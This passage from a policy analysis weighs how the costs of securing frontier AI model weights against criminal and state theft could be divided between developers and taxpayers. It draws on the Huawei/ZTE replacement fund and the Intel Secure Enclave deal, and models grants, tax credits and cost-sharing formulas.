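If Congress copied the nuclear rule for AI, developers would pay for protection against criminals, roughly SL3, and the government would be responsible for stopping foreign states. That division suits nuclear plants better than AI companies. The air force can shoot down a plane without entering the plant, but no agency can protect weights from outside the developer's network, and the same access controls have to stop both criminals and spies. Developers would therefore have to build much of the protection against states themselves, even if taxpayers funded it.

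### The fund to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment

In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American telephone networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Congress later agreed to pay carriers to remove it.

Carriers' approved costs reached $4.98 billion, but Congress first provided only $1.9 billion, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) initially covered about 39.5 percent of each recipient's costs. The FCC borrowed the remaining $3.08 billion from the Treasury only in March 2025. It repaid the loan by September 2026, with help from a spectrum auction that drew $3.57 billion in winning bids (FCC, 2026). Taxpayers still bore most of the cost, because the telephone companies received valuable spectrum for their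 money and the government gave up revenue it could have spent elsewhere.

The work sped up with full funding and a May 2026 deadline. Carriers had finished 53 of 126 projects by June, up from 13 in the December report, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Most of the others received extensions. Over a third of the carriers that sent status updates reported trouble getting replacement equipment.

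The fund rewarded carriers that had ignored the warning, while competitors that had bought more expensive equipment received nothing. An AI developer that expects a similar rescue has a reason to leave out shielding now and let taxpayers pay to add it later, when it will probably cost more.

The FCC controlled its spending well. Less than 0.1% of payments were improper, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Reviewers compared claims with a catalog of typical prices and checked whether the new equipment did more than the old, so that carriers could not buy upgrades at public expense. Both checks would be harder for AI. Nobody has a price catalog for shielded AI racks, and a new chip may be faster as well as more secure, which makes it hard to tell how much of its price is for security.

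### Intel's secure chip facility

Secure Enclave is a federal program to make advanced chips for the military at Intel. Its money came from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. Fortune (2024) reported that officials disputed which agency was responsible for the program and then handled it outside the normal application process.

In August 2025 the Trump administration turned the subsidy into an investment. The government would buy $8.9 billion of Intel stock with $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants and the $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, according to I-Connect007's *Intel, Trump Administration Reach Historic Agreement*. Intel still had to deliver the secure chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the change, saying "America should get the benefit of the bargain" (Fortune, 2025).

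The U.S. government paid $20.47 a share for 433.3 million Intel shares on a day when the stock closed at $24.80, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says U.S. govt will take a 10% ownership stake in Intel* (2025). The shares were worth about $10.7 billion, $1.9 billion more than the government paid. Intel's other shareholders had expected the company to receive the money without giving up stock. They now own a smaller part of the company, so they bore some of the cost.

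The government received no board seat, agreed to vote with the board on most matters, and gave up some control over how Intel performs. According to Converge Digest, the deal removed terms that would have let the government reclaim earlier CHIPS grants, and gave the government the right to buy more shares if Intel's ownership of its chip-making business falls below 51 percent. An AI developer considering a federal grant would have to consider that a later administration might ask for stock in return.

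### What only the government can supply

AI developers cannot easily buy security clearances, intelligence about foreign operations, or simulated attacks by people who do this work for a state. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino propose that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to AI developers and their data centers, and help willing companies detect threats. In an essay for IFP, Nevo also proposes faster clearances for key employees, so that agencies can share classified warnings with them.

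These services are cheap compared with buildings and chips. RAND estimates that a standard operation by a leading state agency costs up to $10 million. If each of Nevo's quarterly tests cost that much, testing six developers would cost up to $240 million a year, or $40 million per developer. Fully imitating an SL5 operation could cost $1 billion, so testers would probably have to attack parts of the system separately. Investigating 500 researchers would cost $3 million, assuming $6,000 per person. Excluding intelligence collection, whose cost is not public, the services come to about 1.4 percent of a $3 billion bill. Even if taxpayers paid for all of them, nearly the whole bill would remain.

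Developers could pay for security services that only the government can supply. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency already bills other agencies for background investigations, and could bill developers too. Charging for warnings makes less sense, because a company that declined to buy one could have its model weights stolen, which would harm everyone.

Developers can pay for guards, locks, shielding and engineers' time themselves. It is harder to decide who should pay for products that nobody sells yet, such as tamper-resistant storage for weights. If one developer pays to develop such a product, its rivals can probably buy it too, so each developer has a reason to wait for another to go first. This is a good argument for public funding for the research.

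Rosen and Covino also want a small pilot site for secure inference, partly to find out what strong security costs. By the earlier estimates, a site with 100 racks would cost about $660 million to $870 million, including security. The pilot would replace many of the assumed prices in those estimates with real ones, which would help companies and legislators.

### Grants, tax credits, public sites and purchases

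Public money achieves little if it pays for security a developer would have bought anyway. A simple test is

public cost per extra dollar of security = subsidy ÷ (spending with it − spending without it).

If a developer would spend $2 billion on security without help and a $1 billion grant raises this to $3 billion, each extra dollar of security costs taxpayers $1. If the grant raises spending to only $2.2 billion, each extra dollar costs them $5. There is a real risk of funding work that developers would do anyway, since Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and related work in 2026 without a grant. An agency could reduce this waste by paying only for measures above a legal minimum. It would still have to choose recipients, and the largest companies have the most staff to write applications. Where there is only one supplier, as with Intel's secure chips, the government may have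 no choice.

Tax credits avoid the need to choose recipients, but they give the same rate to companies that need very different amounts of help. The developer in the earlier example expects to save $2 billion from security that costs $3 billion. A 25 percent credit would lower its cost to $2.25 billion, so it would still refuse, even if its rivals accepted. It would need a credit of more than a third. A developer that expects to save $5 billion would accept a common rule without a credit, but would still receive $750 million. A start-up would get nothing until it had taxable profits, unless the law let it take the credit as cash. Someone would also have to certify the work, because tax inspectors cannot judge whether a room would stop a foreign intelligence service.

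A government-owned site would require much more public money at the start, because the government would have to finance the whole site, at about $35 billion before any extra security. It could recover the ordinary cost by charging developers rent. It would also have to divide the racks among competitors, and a company left without space could fall behind.

Such a site would also make its tenants depend on the state. The government can harm a developer even if it takes no public money. The export-control order of June 2026 kept two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, losing all sales for 18 days would cost about $2.5 billion, nearly as much as a year of strict security. A government that also owned the building could stop research as well as sales.

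Leasing federal land to developers would cost taxpayers much less. A January 2025 executive order made federal sites available for AI data centers, according to CNAS (2025). As a condition of the lease, the government could require developers to build to a stated security level. The developer would own the building but rent the land from the government.

With a purchase commitment, the government promises to buy a secure product once it exists, and pays nothing if nobody delivers. Rosen and Covino suggest that the Department of Energy buy dedicated computing for running models in secure environments. A similar promise could bring secure chips to market. If developing a secure chip cost $500 million, as in the earlier illustration, the government could cover that cost by ordering 1,000 racks and paying an extra $500,000 for each. AI developers could then buy the same chips without paying for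 their development.

The government may not be a large enough customer to support intelligence-grade security across a whole industry. According to IFP, AI-related federal contracts had reached $4.6 billion in value by August 2023, spread over many suppliers and uses. A detailed specification can also favor the company that helped write it. A promise to buy influences suppliers only to the extent that they trust the next administration to keep it, and the suspension of the Pentagon's certification rule has probably not helped.

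### Companies that can raise tens of billions

The simplest argument against all these subsidies is that frontier developers are rich. For the hypothetical developer with $50 billion in revenue and $100 billion in capital spending, spending $3 billion on security would equal 6 percent of revenue and 3 percent of capital spending. Nuclear owners spent a roughly similar share of their costs on security. A subsidy would take money from taxpayers, many of them poor, and give it to shareholders who could have paid.

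The leading AI companies can probably afford this security, but they may not be willing to pay for it. In early 2005 the power-generation unit of Exelon, the largest nuclear operator, tripled its quarterly income to $320 million, according to Time, yet the nuclear industry still opposed proposals for stronger security. Developers' wealth is therefore a reason to require them by law to pay rather than leave the decision to them.

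The argument is weaker for smaller developers, which face the same attackers with much less revenue. The Huawei fund is a rough precedent. Carriers with two million or fewer customers eventually received funding for all of their approved costs, while a larger one, Level 3, was offered 29.79 percent. The FCC based Level 3's share on the money left after funding the smaller carriers, not on what the company could afford. Congress could likewise reserve its help for AI developers below a certain revenue. It would need to phase the help out as revenue rises, or a company could lose hundreds of millions of dollars by passing the limit.

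Rich companies also have little reason to pay for research that their rivals can use, or for tests that only a state can perform. Congress could fund both by charging the developers a fee instead of using general taxes.

### Splitting a $3 billion bill

Suppose strict security costs a developer $3 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by 10 percentage points, as in the earlier model of when companies would adopt it. If whoever creates the risk pays, the developer receives the whole bill. If beneficiaries pay, the developer and the government divide it in proportion to the losses each side avoids:

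developer's share = *L* ÷ (*L* + *H*),

where *L* is the developer's own loss from a theft and *H* is the external harm. The 10 percentage points cancel out, because they reduce both losses equally.

The table assumes that every major developer faces the same cost, so each can raise prices enough to recover 60 percent of what it pays. Each developer deducts the rest from profits taxed at 21 percent. The calculation leaves out any tax on public support and any sales lost to higher prices.

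| Billions of dollars a year | Risk creator pays | Beneficiaries pay (*L* = 20, *H* = 80) | Beneficiaries pay (*L* = 50, *H* = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill sent to the developer | 3.00 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Bill sent to the government | 0 | 2.40 | 1.50 |
| Finally borne by customers | 1.80 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Finally borne by taxpayers | 0.25 | 2.45 | 1.63 |
| Finally borne by shareholders | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

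Customers bear the most when the developer is billed for the whole cost, although the prices they pay rise by only 3.6 percent. If only one developer had to pay, it couldn't raise prices nearly as much without losing customers to its rivals. If it recovered only a tenth of the cost through higher prices, its shareholders would bear $2.13 billion instead of $0.95 billion.

Splitting the cost according to benefit can make taxpayers pay more than is needed to change the developer's behavior. Under a common rule, if *L* is $20 billion, a little over $1 billion would be enough, but the government would pay $2.4 billion. If *L* is $50 billion, the developer would need no help, so the government's $1.5 billion would buy no extra security.

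Without a common rule, the developer would refuse both offers, because falling behind its rivals would cost it $5 billion, more than either subsidy.
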